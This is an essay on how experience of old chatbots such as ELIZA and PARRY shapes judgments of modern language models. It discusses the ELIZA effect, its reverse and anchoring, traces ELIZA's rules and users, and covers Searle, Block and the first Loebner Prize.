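# How experience of old chatbots distorts judgments of what language models can do

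## The ELIZA effect, its reverse, and anchoring

The first famous chatbot was ELIZA, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and rearranged the sentence by rules from a script (Weizenbaum, 1966). Chatbots have become far more capable since then, but people still judge new ones by earlier ones. This can lead some to see a mind in a simple program and others to assume that a capable system only follows simple rules like ELIZA's. One possible explanation is anchoring, the habit of starting from an earlier value and moving too little from it, but ordinary caution or ignorance can look much the same.

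Most chatbots people use in 2026 run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network predicts text well, and the network uses those numbers to produce its replies. Nobody writes the replies, or the rules for producing them, in advance. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) briefly contrasts LLMs with ELIZA, which used fixed scripts and learned nothing from natural language.

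### Reading a mind into the text

The ELIZA effect is the error of attributing understanding, feeling or intelligence to a program because its text reads as if a person wrote it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it in a 1995 book chapter, and *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review* (Harkness, 2017) reproduces the main passages. His definition covers people who read "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer has strung together. In an example he calls trivial, a cash machine prints "THANK YOU" after a deposit and a customer thinks the machine is grateful.

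Few people would think a cash machine has a mind, but the mistake is easier to make in conversation. Through most of history, open-ended, responsive language came only from people, so anyone who assumed a speaker behind fluent words was nearly always right. *LLMorphism* (2026) treats the attribution of minds to LLMs as an overuse of that rule, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to seeing a face where there is none. Weizenbaum had noticed that users supply much of the meaning themselves. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about a program that had no knowledge of boats or anything else.

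Few people dispute that the ELIZA effect was an error in the case of ELIZA itself. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* assessed the program under a range of competing views about what consciousness requires, starting each at a one-in-six chance that ELIZA was conscious. Even under the view most favorable to ELIZA, the probability fell to 3 percent.

Current systems are harder cases, partly because people can overrate complex systems too. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) applies the term "ELIZA effect" to ChatGPT while granting that ChatGPT is far more complex than ELIZA. The science writer James Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, applies it to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in May 2026 published two essays about long conversations with Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic. Dawkins gave Claude the text of an unfinished novel, found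 the response subtle and intelligent, and decided that Claude was conscious. Anyone can check his judgment of the response by reading it next to the novel, but there is no agreed test for whether Claude is conscious. Gleick is right to object to inferring an inner life from good comments, since fluent text is weak evidence for one, but that doesn't mean the comments were bad.

### Taking a new system for an old trick

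The reverse ELIZA effect is the error of judging a new system to be no more than an old trick because it resembles earlier programs that were. Suppose a shop's help window has for years matched keywords and offered the same four menu items. The shop then puts an LLM behind the same window. A regular customer types two words, expects the menu, and never describes the problem, which the new system could have solved. (Judges in chatbot contests sometimes make a different mistake and take a human typist for a program. That one has its own name, the confederate effect.)

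The reverse effect often involves dismissing a language model as "just" something simpler. *Against LLM reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that there is some truth in calling LLMs "just" autocomplete or "just" enormous look-up tables. It objects to the accompanying assumptions that an LLM can only repeat what it has memorised and must fail on anything unlike its training data. Those are claims about performance and need testing. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a related mistake, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is refusing to count a method as real competence because it differs from how humans do the task.

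The story of ELIZA encourages this kind of reasoning because it is usually told as a warning, although the warning was about one program at one time. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) draws the usual moral, that knowing the program better shows its users were fooled, then adds that the limits of such systems are shrinking quickly.

People often confuse the reverse ELIZA effect with the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect. According to Gonçalves, Alan Turing was at first content with chess as a test of machine intelligence, but his critics were unimpressed by a game bound by rules and demanded a command of language. Machines have since learned language from patterns of use, and Gonçalves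 asks who would have said beforehand that language required no intelligence.

The reverse ELIZA effect makes people underestimate what a system can do, while people showing the AI effect may judge its abilities correctly but discount them as evidence of intelligence. Predictions made in advance can distinguish the two. Suppose you ask two sceptics whether a model will solve a problem that it can in fact solve. The one who mistakes the model for an old trick will wrongly say no. The one who is moving the definition of intelligence may well say yes, then add that solving such problems never took intelligence.

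One person can do both in turn. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complained of a "shell game" in which people greet each dramatic AI result by saying that of course AI can do that, nobody denied it, and the time to worry is when it does the next thing. According to Aaronson, these people had in fact denied it. So they made a wrong forecast, perhaps because of the reverse ELIZA effect, and then devalued the achievement. The critics described in Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* are closer to a pure case of the AI effect. They accept that LLMs pass professional examinations and solve olympiad problems, but call the performance "mere mimicry".

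People are sometimes right to think less of a program's achievement once they learn how it works. Weizenbaum began his paper with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". An observer who learns how a program works thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. He wanted readers to do this to ELIZA, and they were right to. In a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes, Turing had similarly observed that two people can disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them has found out its rules. When the rules are as short as ELIZA's, they are excellent evidence of the program's limits, because a reader can see from the script what it will never manage. Knowing that an LLM predicts text does not reveal its limits in the same way.

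### Anchoring

The idea of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries among the members of the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Participants could see that the number had nothing to do with the United Nations, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

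In another experiment, two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, and their median guess was 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in rising order, and their median guess was 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students apparently made their own anchor from the first few multiplications, rather than being given one, and did not adjust far enough from it. This is somewhat closer to the case of chatbots, where people also bring their own starting point.

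The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* ties anchoring to numerical prediction, and a remembered chatbot is not a number, so "anchoring on an old chatbot" extends the term. In this extended sense, a person starts from what the old chatbot could do and allows for too little improvement. The extension is reasonable but imperfect, because the number on the wheel of fortune in the paper's experiment carried no information, while an old chatbot carries some.

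Tversky and Kahneman also described another habit that could produce the same dismissals. People judge whether a thing belongs to a class by how much it resembles the class. When told that Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail, they guess that he is a librarian and ignore that there are many more farmers than librarians. Somebody who sees a text box and a cheerful greeting and classes the new system as a scripted chatbot may be judging by resemblance, not adjusting from an anchor. Judging by resemblance would probably leave their estimate of the system's abilities at the level of the old chatbots, while anchoring leaves it somewhere between the old level and the new one.

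A simple model makes the idea of moving too little exact:

J = A + k(E − A)

J is the person's judgment, A is the anchor, E is what current evidence supports, and k is the fraction of the distance from A to E that the judgment moves, between 0 and 1. The judgment matches the evidence when k = 1 and stays at the anchor when k = 0.

As an invented example, suppose a user is estimating the percentage of a set of office tasks that a chatbot can complete. The user remembers an old system that managed 20%, the evidence on the new one supports 80%, and k is 0.4. The judgment is 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44%, which is much too low. Another user has watched an impressive demonstration and starts from 90%, when the evidence supports 60%. With the same k, the judgment is 90 − 0.4 × 30 = 78%, which is too high. Anchoring can therefore make a judgment too high after a strong first impression or too low after a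 poor one.

The wheel experiment allows a rough estimate of k. If both groups had the same k and would have settled on the same E without a wheel, then 1 − k is 20/55, because their anchors were 55 points apart and their medians 20 points apart. That puts k at about 0.64 and E at about 34%, so people moved a little under two thirds of the way from an arbitrary number to the estimate they would have given without it. There is no reason to expect the same figure for chatbots.

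E has to stand for the estimate that all the evidence supports, including old experience at its proper weight. A statistician who combines an old estimate with a new measurement uses an equation of the same form, with k set by how reliable each one is, and rightly arrives at a value between the two. If E stood only for the latest demonstration, every careful person would look anchored.

### Anchoring and its rivals

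Three things would show anchoring in real judgments. First, people's opinions of a new system should follow the old system they know. If two groups get identical facts about a new model, the group that used a good predecessor should rate it higher than the group that used a clumsy one. Second, people's opinions should move less than the evidence warrants. Third, their opinions should shift when something else replaces the old experience.

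None of these is enough alone. Tversky and Kahneman reported that people often underrate evidence even in problems that involve no old example. If someone draws 12 red balls and 8 white from an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour, the odds that the urn is mostly red are 16 to 1, but people's intuitive odds are far less extreme. So the fact that someone revises a judgment too little does not show where they started. Replacing the old experience is tricky as well, because an afternoon with a current model both removes the old impression and supplies new facts. A cleaner design keeps the facts about the new system fixed and varies only the old experience, and researchers have run experiments along these lines with AI systems.

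The most mundane alternative to anchoring is that the person has never seen the evidence. Somebody who has used only a weak free chatbot and thinks poorly of chatbots may have correctly weighed everything they know. Professional testers can end up in a similar position when they miss outside factors that keep a competent model from performing well, which Millière and Rathkopf call "auxiliary oversight." If ignorance is the only problem, good evidence should fully correct the person's judgment, whereas an anchored person would adjust only partway.

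Low expectations can also be a reasonable prior, a belief that fitted the evidence when it was formed. In a 2017 interview, Quartz's *Q&A*, Hofstadter described Google Translate turning a German sentence about a maid who brought in the soup into "The maid entered the soup". That was a real failure, and it would become an anchor only for someone who still held it against a 2026 model without trying the sentence again. The mathematician Daniel Litt, the subject of Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, bet that AI would not write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and had conceded by August 2026. His forecast was wrong, but he gave it up when the evidence arrived, whereas people who are anchored tend to adjust too little.

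Some disagreements are about what "understanding" means. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, Suchman (2026) returns to ELIZA and argues that the differences that matter between people and machines have persisted through every change of technique. Her argument concerns how people make sense of each other together in an open world, which she holds no computation can capture, and she adds that the point is not to diminish what the systems can do. A model could pass every test in mathematics without bearing on her claim. Her position can look like a sixty-year-old anchor, but the formula does not apply to it because she is not estimating the quantity that E measures.

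Motive is another possible explanation. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, and that many recent statements about AI reflect this. The statements may still be true. Tversky and Kahneman ruled out wishful thinking as the source of their results partly because people made severe errors even when they were rewarded for accuracy. This suggests a way to tell motive from anchoring. If paying sceptics for accuracy makes their forecasts noticeably better, anchoring was probably not the cause of their errors.

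Finally, the critic may be right about the system. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes using LLMs heavily in mathematical research, to find references and counterexamples and to attempt proofs, and reports that they still need considerable supervision. Idrissi gives promising arguments to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong, and then reads the arguments critically. Memories of an old chatbot can't explain this assessment, which comes from working with LLMs. One way to check a criticism is to test whether the current system still has the fault the critic names.

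## ELIZA and the people who used it, 1964–1976

Joseph Weizenbaum, a software engineer who had come to MIT from General Electric, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. It ran on a large shared computer, and people used it from an electric typewriter that also typed out the replies. Weizenbaum printed the program's rules in his 1966 paper, so readers can easily check what it could and couldn't do. It is harder to establish what its users thought of it, because most of the stories come from Weizenbaum himself, and he told some of them years afterwards.

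### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA was a general program for transforming sentences. It could do nothing without a script, a separate list of keywords and rules. The famous script, DOCTOR, made it respond roughly like a psychotherapist, and other scripts worked in Welsh and German. The largest keyword list Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about 50 words.

The program read a sentence from left to right, looking up each word in the list and swapping pronouns as it went, so that "my" became "your" and "you" became "I". Because it swapped one word at a time, "You are very helpful" became "I are very helpful", and Weizenbaum wrote the rules to match the bad grammar. At a comma or a full stop, the program dropped everything after the mark if it had already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it hadn't, so it only ever worked on one phrase.

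ELIZA ranked its keywords and built its reply on the highest-ranked one it found. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains two keywords, "I" and "everybody", and a reply built on "I" would be the dull "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk about everybody usually have somebody particular in mind, so ELIZA could ask who it was. In DOCTOR, "computer" and "machine" had the highest rank, 50, and led to questions such as whether computers worried the user.

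Each keyword came with templates for splitting the sentence into parts (Weizenbaum's "decomposition rules") and patterns for building a reply from those parts ("reassembly rules"). The sample conversation in the paper includes the line "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and the printed script shows how ELIZA handled it:

1. "Well" is not a keyword, so the program drops it at the comma.
2. "My" is a keyword of rank 2. The program changes it to "your" and changes "me" to "you". No other word is on the list, which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here".
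3. The first template for "my" is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words. It needs a family word, such as "mother", somewhere after "your". The script doesn't count "boyfriend" as family, so the template fails.
4. The next template, (0 YOUR 0), fits anything containing "your". It splits the text into three parts: nothing, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".
5. The first reply pattern for that template is (YOUR 3), meaning the word "your" followed by the third part. ELIZA types YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

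Each time another sentence fit the same template, ELIZA used the next pattern on that template's list, and it repeated a pattern only after using them all. Its expressions of sympathy also came from a template, which looked for the words "sad," "unhappy," "depressed" or "sick" and produced replies such as I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED.

ELIZA mentions the boyfriend again at the end of the conversation. Whenever "my" was the top keyword, the program also made a second reply from one of four special patterns, picked at random, and stored it. Much later the user, who has been talking about her father, types "Bullies", which isn't a keyword. ELIZA normally answered such messages with a stock remark such as PLEASE GO ON, but if a counter was in the right state it used the oldest stored reply instead. Here it prints the stored question of whether that has anything to do with the fact that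 her boyfriend made her come here. The reply reads as though a therapist has connected a bullying father with a domineering boyfriend, but the program printed an old sentence because it had found no keyword.

In a follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that only this last line had any real link to earlier parts of the conversation. Any other continuity readers had noticed was an illusion, because each reply from the 411-line program answered only the sentence just before it.

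### Why the script was a therapist

DOCTOR imitated therapists who followed Carl Rogers, who encourage patients to keep talking and often repeat the patients' own words. Weizenbaum chose the setting because a psychiatrist is "free to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". Patients assume that a psychiatrist's odd questions are part of the technique, so Weizenbaum did not need to store facts about the subjects they raised.

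Weizenbaum also prepared the users. According to his 1967 paper, a new user had to imagine having a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend to be talking to one, and stay in the role throughout. ELIZA's replies got worse very quickly when someone stepped out of it. This matters for the stories below, because a person who has agreed to play a patient will say what patients say.

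Weizenbaum thought the illusion could break. He expected people to excuse an odd reply, and perhaps even to think more highly of their partner because of it, until the excuses became too many and the impression collapsed. He wrote in 1966 that the crucial test of understanding was whether the listener could draw valid conclusions from what it was told, and he didn't think that keeping a conversation going proved much. He gave the example of a man who says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife. A better program would infer that the man was widowed or divorced, or perhaps confused. DOCTOR has "wife" on its list of family words, so it might well have asked him to say more about his family.

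### What Weizenbaum said he was building

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper presents ELIZA as a program "for the study of" conversation between people and machines. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, takes that wording seriously and argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for experiments on how people interpret what a computer tells them, and that the chatbot was only a demonstration. The 1966 paper supports this reading well, since Weizenbaum asks in it how far one could degrade the program before people stopped believing in it, and how much depends on what they hear beforehand. An outline with his signature, recently found in the MIT archives, describes experiments, which he never ran, on how people come to feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they typed.

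Weizenbaum was interested in how programs could fool people before he wrote ELIZA. In 1962 he published "How to make a computer appear intelligent", a short article on a program that played a board game. Shrager recounts that the article sarcastically proposed measuring the success of such a program's author by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on.

Shrager's case is partly convincing. But in the 1966 paper Weizenbaum also anticipated a program that would store facts about the world, build up a picture of the person it was talking to, and learn from its conversations. The 1967 paper describes a newer version of ELIZA that moved in that direction. This version treated "maybe" as "no" after asking whether the user had given the real reason for something, and as "yes" when discussing a headache. So Weizenbaum wanted both to study the illusion and to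 make a program that depended on it less.

Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), summarising their book *Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, 2026), count at least five versions of the program between 1965 and 1968. They also found scripts for teaching arithmetic, for psychiatric research and for parodying Richard Nixon. The team located the original code only in 2021, and until then people had known ELIZA through copies. According to Shrager, a programmer named Bernie Cosell wrote one from the published description soon after 1966, and it spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. A version for home computers followed in 1977. People who remember ELIZA as a trick with one script are usually remembering one of these copies.

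People who know the history well can still misjudge newer systems. In a footnote, Shrager writes that once a user refers back to something earlier in the conversation, LLMs are "essentially as lost as ELIZA". That was already wrong in 2024, when users could routinely ask a chatbot about something they had told it several messages before. Shrager explains in the same footnote that an LLM processes the whole previous conversation to produce each word, whereas ELIZA discarded nearly everything it received. Shrager knows exactly how ELIZA worked, but this mistake looks like the reverse ELIZA effect.

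### What users did, and how anyone knows

The earliest report of a mistaken user is one sentence in the 1966 paper, where Weizenbaum says that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He doesn't say how many or what they had been told. Their mistake differs from the ELIZA effect because they thought a person was typing, which was understandable on a system that many people shared, each at their own typewriter. Someone who thinks this attributes understanding to an imaginary person and may have no opinion about what programs can do.

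The best-known user is Weizenbaum's secretary. He told her story in 1967, so we don't have to rely only on what he remembered when he was older and angrier. She had watched him work on the program for a long time, and then asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

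Weizenbaum told the story again in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in a passage that Berry and Ciston (2024) reproduce. The events are nearly the same, but this time he used them to show how deeply people became involved with the program and how "unequivocally they anthropomorphized it". Later writers have made the story more dramatic. In IEEE Spectrum's retelling, the secretary "insisted" that he leave, although her question began "Would you mind".

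Her own account is missing. Berry and Ciston searched staff lists and archives for her, and their team discussed whether Weizenbaum had made her up or combined several people into one. They concluded that she really had used ELIZA, though the evidence they quote is Weizenbaum's own 1967 paper. By August 2024 they believed they knew her name but had not decided how to make it public.

People often confuse her with the "young lady" of the sample conversation, whose lines are even weaker evidence about users. Berry and Ciston compared the surviving versions and found that someone had tidied the text before publication. In a version from March 1965, the user hopes to get along better with her father, and her mother does not appear. In the printed version, she hopes to get along with her mother. They think Weizenbaum probably assembled the conversation from several sessions. The printed script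 does produce the replies traced above, so these changes do little harm to the explanation of the program, but they make the conversation unreliable as a record of one unhappy woman confiding in a machine.

In a 1972 interview with the historian Pamela McCorduck, which Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum recalled that many psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, had urged him to develop ELIZA for clinical use. He called them "instant converts". This account of their number and enthusiasm relies on his memory. He also remembered a group of psychiatrists at Massachusetts General Hospital who were cautious and helped him hold off the others.

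The convert Weizenbaum named was Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who published his views at the time. But "instant convert" doesn't describe him well. Shrager shows that Weizenbaum thanked Colby for advice in a 1963 paper on programming tools, and that Colby was publishing on computer models of neurosis by 1964. Colby had reasons to want a computer therapist before DOCTOR could have impressed him.

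The main evidence for another reaction is Weizenbaum's 1976 book, in which he wrote that many people took ELIZA as a general solution to the problem of making computers understand language. This surprised him because he had argued the reverse. In his 1967 paper, he wrote that nobody understands anybody completely, since that would require sharing the other person's entire life, and that understanding is only ever good enough for some purpose. If people did draw the conclusion he described, it would be the clearest case of the ELIZA effect in this episode, because it is a false claim about what the program could do. But he was describing a general mood nearly a decade later, and his account doesn't show whether the belief was common among specialists or whether he had only heard it a few times in casual conversation.

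Weizenbaum's 1966 paper contains no count of users and no comparison between groups. The nearest thing to controlled observation came from Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch, psychiatrists at Massachusetts General Hospital who published two papers on their work with ELIZA in 1967. Shrager explains that they wanted one side of a conversation to always behave in the same way so that they could study the other side. They were not trying to measure what people believed about computers, but they complained that the program's plausible replies often led to disputes about whether the computer was intelligent. Their complaint is independent evidence from the time that people disagreed about ELIZA, which implies that some were unimpressed. Researchers have since found original transcripts of these sessions in the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, and have shown that the hospital's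 script reproduces the program's side exactly. These transcripts are a much better source on how people talked to ELIZA than the edited sample conversation.

### Weizenbaum against Colby

Colby, Watt and Gilbert argued for computer therapy in *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy* (1966), which described their own program, similar to ELIZA. Their main argument was that mental hospitals had too few therapists. A time-shared computer might handle several hundred patients an hour, and human therapists would stay in charge of designing and running the system. They also described a therapist as someone who takes in information and makes decisions by rules that serve short-term and long-term goals. If that is right, a machine can do at least part of the job.

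Weizenbaum quoted this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* as an example of what had gone wrong. He had supposed that helping someone with an emotional problem required sharing, to some degree, in that person's experience of it. He wondered what psychiatrists thought they were doing with their patients if they saw a parody of one interviewing technique as the beginning of a treatment.

Weizenbaum concluded that there are things computers should not do, even if they can. He included psychotherapy and other work that depends on respect and understanding between people. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that computers had only strengthened older pressures that had pushed man towards "an ever more mechanistic image of himself". On this view, Colby's mistake was to describe the therapist as an information processor, which made it easy to believe that a computer could replace one.

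Because the argument is moral, a better program doesn't refute it, and people who cite ELIZA to show that a later system can't understand something get no support from it. Weizenbaum had set a lenient standard for understanding in 1967, when he wrote that it was too much to demand that a machine have the same images in mind as the speaker, since by that standard no human understands another. He added that people who said machines would never understand certain ideas could mean at most that machines would not understand them tolerably well, because the ideas belonged to purposes that didn't suit machines.

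IEEE Spectrum reads the book more psychologically, as saying that modern people had become so isolated that they put aside their judgment to believe a program cared about them. ELIZA's users are too little evidence for such a broad claim. They were mostly people around MIT and a Boston hospital who were trying a novelty, and some had been told to act like patients. They may have been lonely, but curiosity would explain most of what Weizenbaum reported.

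Colby was not persuaded, and he kept working on computer therapy for decades. He also wrote PARRY, a simulation of a paranoid patient. His earlier argument about the shortage of therapists also serves as a reply to the book. A patient in an understaffed hospital may have no therapist to lose, so the program should be compared with having no therapist at all. This is a strong reply if the program helps, but the 1966 paper was a preliminary report and did not show that it does. Weizenbaum could also object that a cheap substitute gives hospitals a reason never to hire therapists.

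Colby could think ELIZA useful without thinking that it understood anyone, just as a workbook may help anxious people without understanding them. He may have been far too optimistic about what simple rules could achieve, but that would be an error about treatment, which a clinical trial could expose. Weizenbaum treated Colby's enthusiasm and his own secretary's request as signs of the same delusion, although neither Colby nor the secretary had said that the program understood.

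### Confiding and believing

In the 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". A delusion is a false belief, and the secretary's request that he leave doesn't reveal one. By his own account, she knew what ELIZA was. He was her boss and was watching her type. Someone writing in a diary would also ask him to leave, without believing that the diary could understand her.

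Unlike a diary, ELIZA answered. If she wanted the answers, she may have felt that they came from something that had taken in what she typed. Weizenbaum's 1966 account of conversation supports this. He wrote that speakers routinely credit their partner with knowledge and insight. There is no obvious reason they would stop doing so at a typewriter. Shrager describes a similar mechanism and sees nothing abnormal in it. He thinks people interpreted ELIZA's replies as they interpret everything else they hear, and that ordinary misinterpretations are usually easy to correct.

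Garfinkel, who studied how people make sense of one another, had a similar view. Shrager quotes a description of Garfinkel's interest in how a chatbot leaves its users to make sense of its replies, and how they come away feeling that they have had a real conversation. Garfinkel had earlier given people random yes-or-no answers to their questions, and many found the advice sensible. They too were supplying the meaning themselves, although they believed a person was answering.

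Asking the secretary to predict what ELIZA could do would have helped show whether she held false beliefs about the program or was just using it. For example, would it notice if she contradicted herself, or could it tell a serious problem from a trivial one? She would have been wrong about the program if she had said yes, but if she had said no and kept typing, she would have been using it to think aloud or playing the game she had been asked to play.

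Another way to test whether people confided in ELIZA because they thought it understood them would be to tell them that it didn't. IEEE Spectrum reports, without giving a source, that people stayed just as intimate with ELIZA after Weizenbaum had told them it understood nothing, and that this alarmed him. If this happened, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a false belief led people to confide, since correcting the belief should have stopped them. It fits better with the idea that people enjoyed the exercise and didn't much mind what they were talking to. It also fits with a feeling of being understood that persists even when a person knows better, as a visual illusion persists after someone has measured the lines. A person in that state might confide in ELIZA every day and still describe accurately what it could do.

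## How later programs were compared with ELIZA, 1972–2018

By the 1990s, ELIZA was the usual example of a machine that only seems to understand. Weizenbaum's 1976 book had encouraged this, and so did later chatbots that relied on much the same tricks. The philosopher John Searle named ELIZA among the programs that he argued understood nothing. People who took a new chatbot for a slightly bigger ELIZA in these decades were usually right.

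### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist whose plans for computer therapy Weizenbaum attacked, published a simulation of a paranoid patient in 1971. The program, which became known as PARRY, had more internal machinery than ELIZA. Colby and Hilf (1972) sketch how it worked in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...*. PARRY checked each sentence the interviewer typed for signs of hostile intent. An insult such as "You are mentally ill" raised a number representing anger, and a threat of electric shock raised one representing fear. A third number, for mistrust, depended on those two. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. PARRY then chose a reply from prewritten lists, based on the three numbers and the topics already raised.

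Colby tested PARRY in what may have been the first controlled experiment modelled on the Turing test, as Shieber (1994) notes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. (In Turing's test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.) Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, or 51 percent. Psychiatrists might simply know too little about computers, so Colby and Hilf sent the same transcripts to 100 members of a computing society. This time 67 replied and 32 were right, or 48 percent. Guessing would give 50. (History of Information gives 48 percent as the psychiatrists'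 score, but in the 1972 report it belongs to the computer scientists.)

With only 41 replies, the result is compatible with psychiatrists in general getting anywhere from about 36 to 66 percent right, so they may have had some ability to spot the program. A bigger problem is that the judges could only read and couldn't ask their own questions. Colby and Hilf admitted that the 1971 program would fail if expert judges interviewed it, because its language ability was too limited.

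Simulating paranoia also made the program's evasions look realistic, since a suspicious patient might dodge a question or change the subject. In 1974 Weizenbaum mocked this by announcing his own model of infantile autism, which responded "not at all" and ran on a typewriter with no computer attached. The joke is crude about autism, but he was right that matching a patient's behaviour shows little if the behaviour is easy to produce.

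In 1972, researchers connected PARRY to ELIZA over the ARPANET. In one exchange, which History of Information takes from Colby's obituary, PARRY printed a complaint that ELIZA had a one-track mind. ELIZA turned the complaint into a question, and PARRY, apparently triggered by the word "track", began its story about going to the racetrack.

### The Chinese room and the lookup table

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers were claiming by the late 1970s that computers already understood some natural language. Searle set out to refute them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger,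 but the program could answer that he didn't because it had stored information about what happens in restaurants.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook. The rules identify Chinese symbols only by shape and tell him which ones to hand back when he receives others. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and the ones he hands back are answers. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

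The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. He doesn't understand Chinese, but perhaps he, the rule book and the scratch paper together do. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This assumes that he would be aware of any understanding the memorised rules produced. Someone who doubts that can say that the process in his head understands Chinese even though he, asked in English, knows nothing about it. Searle finds this absurd because the process only shuffles shapes. But his opponents think that understanding consists of shuffling symbols in the right way, so both sides are close to assuming what they want to prove. The argument shows that a man can run a program without understanding what it is about, but it is less convincing about the system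 as a whole.

Searle wrote that his argument applied equally to ELIZA, to SHRDLU (Terry Winograd's program, which followed typed instructions about a simulated world of toy blocks), and to any other computer simulation of the mind. These programs differ greatly in ability. ELIZA could not have told anyone whether the man ate the hamburger, but Searle assumes that the room in his story can answer every such question as well as a native speaker. So the argument cannot be used to predict that a program will get something wrong. He said as much when he limited his attack to "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as powerful tools for studying the mind.

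Searle also granted that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to think it had a mind, until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. Learning ELIZA's rules also revealed what the program couldn't do. But the Chinese room can answer every question, so learning that it runs on a rule book doesn't reveal any questions it would fail to answer.

Ned Block, a philosopher at MIT, reached a related conclusion in a 1981 paper, "Psychologism and Behaviorism". He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. A machine could search this table for a conversation that began exactly as the present one had, and print the next line. It would pass any Turing test of that length, yet the only intelligence involved would be the programmers'. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its replies as well as on how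 good they are.

Nobody could build Block's table. If a judge typed only ten messages, and each could be any of a million sensible sentences, the table would have to cover 1,000,000¹⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, while the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. This doesn't affect Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be possible in principle, but it matters for judging real programs. A program that converses well for an hour on any subject can't be looking up whole conversations, so it must be producing its replies from something far more compact. That could still fall short of understanding, but it is more than a table. Block's argument, like Searle's, also sets no limit on how well a program can perform, because his machine converses perfectly.

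### The Loebner Prize

Real chatbots were far less capable than these imaginary machines. On 8 November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston hosted the first contest for a prize founded by Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment. The organisers knew that no program could pass a full Turing test, so they made the test easier. Each program or human participant kept to one topic. The judges were members of the public with no special knowledge of computer science, and they had to chat naturally, without "trickery or guile".

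Ten judges spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. They ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the programs ended and the people began. On average, both people ranked above every program. But the judges placed a program on the human side of the line eight times out of 60. Five of those mistakes involved the winner, Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Two more involved a program by Colby that discussed relationship problems, and the last involved a simulated seven-year-old.

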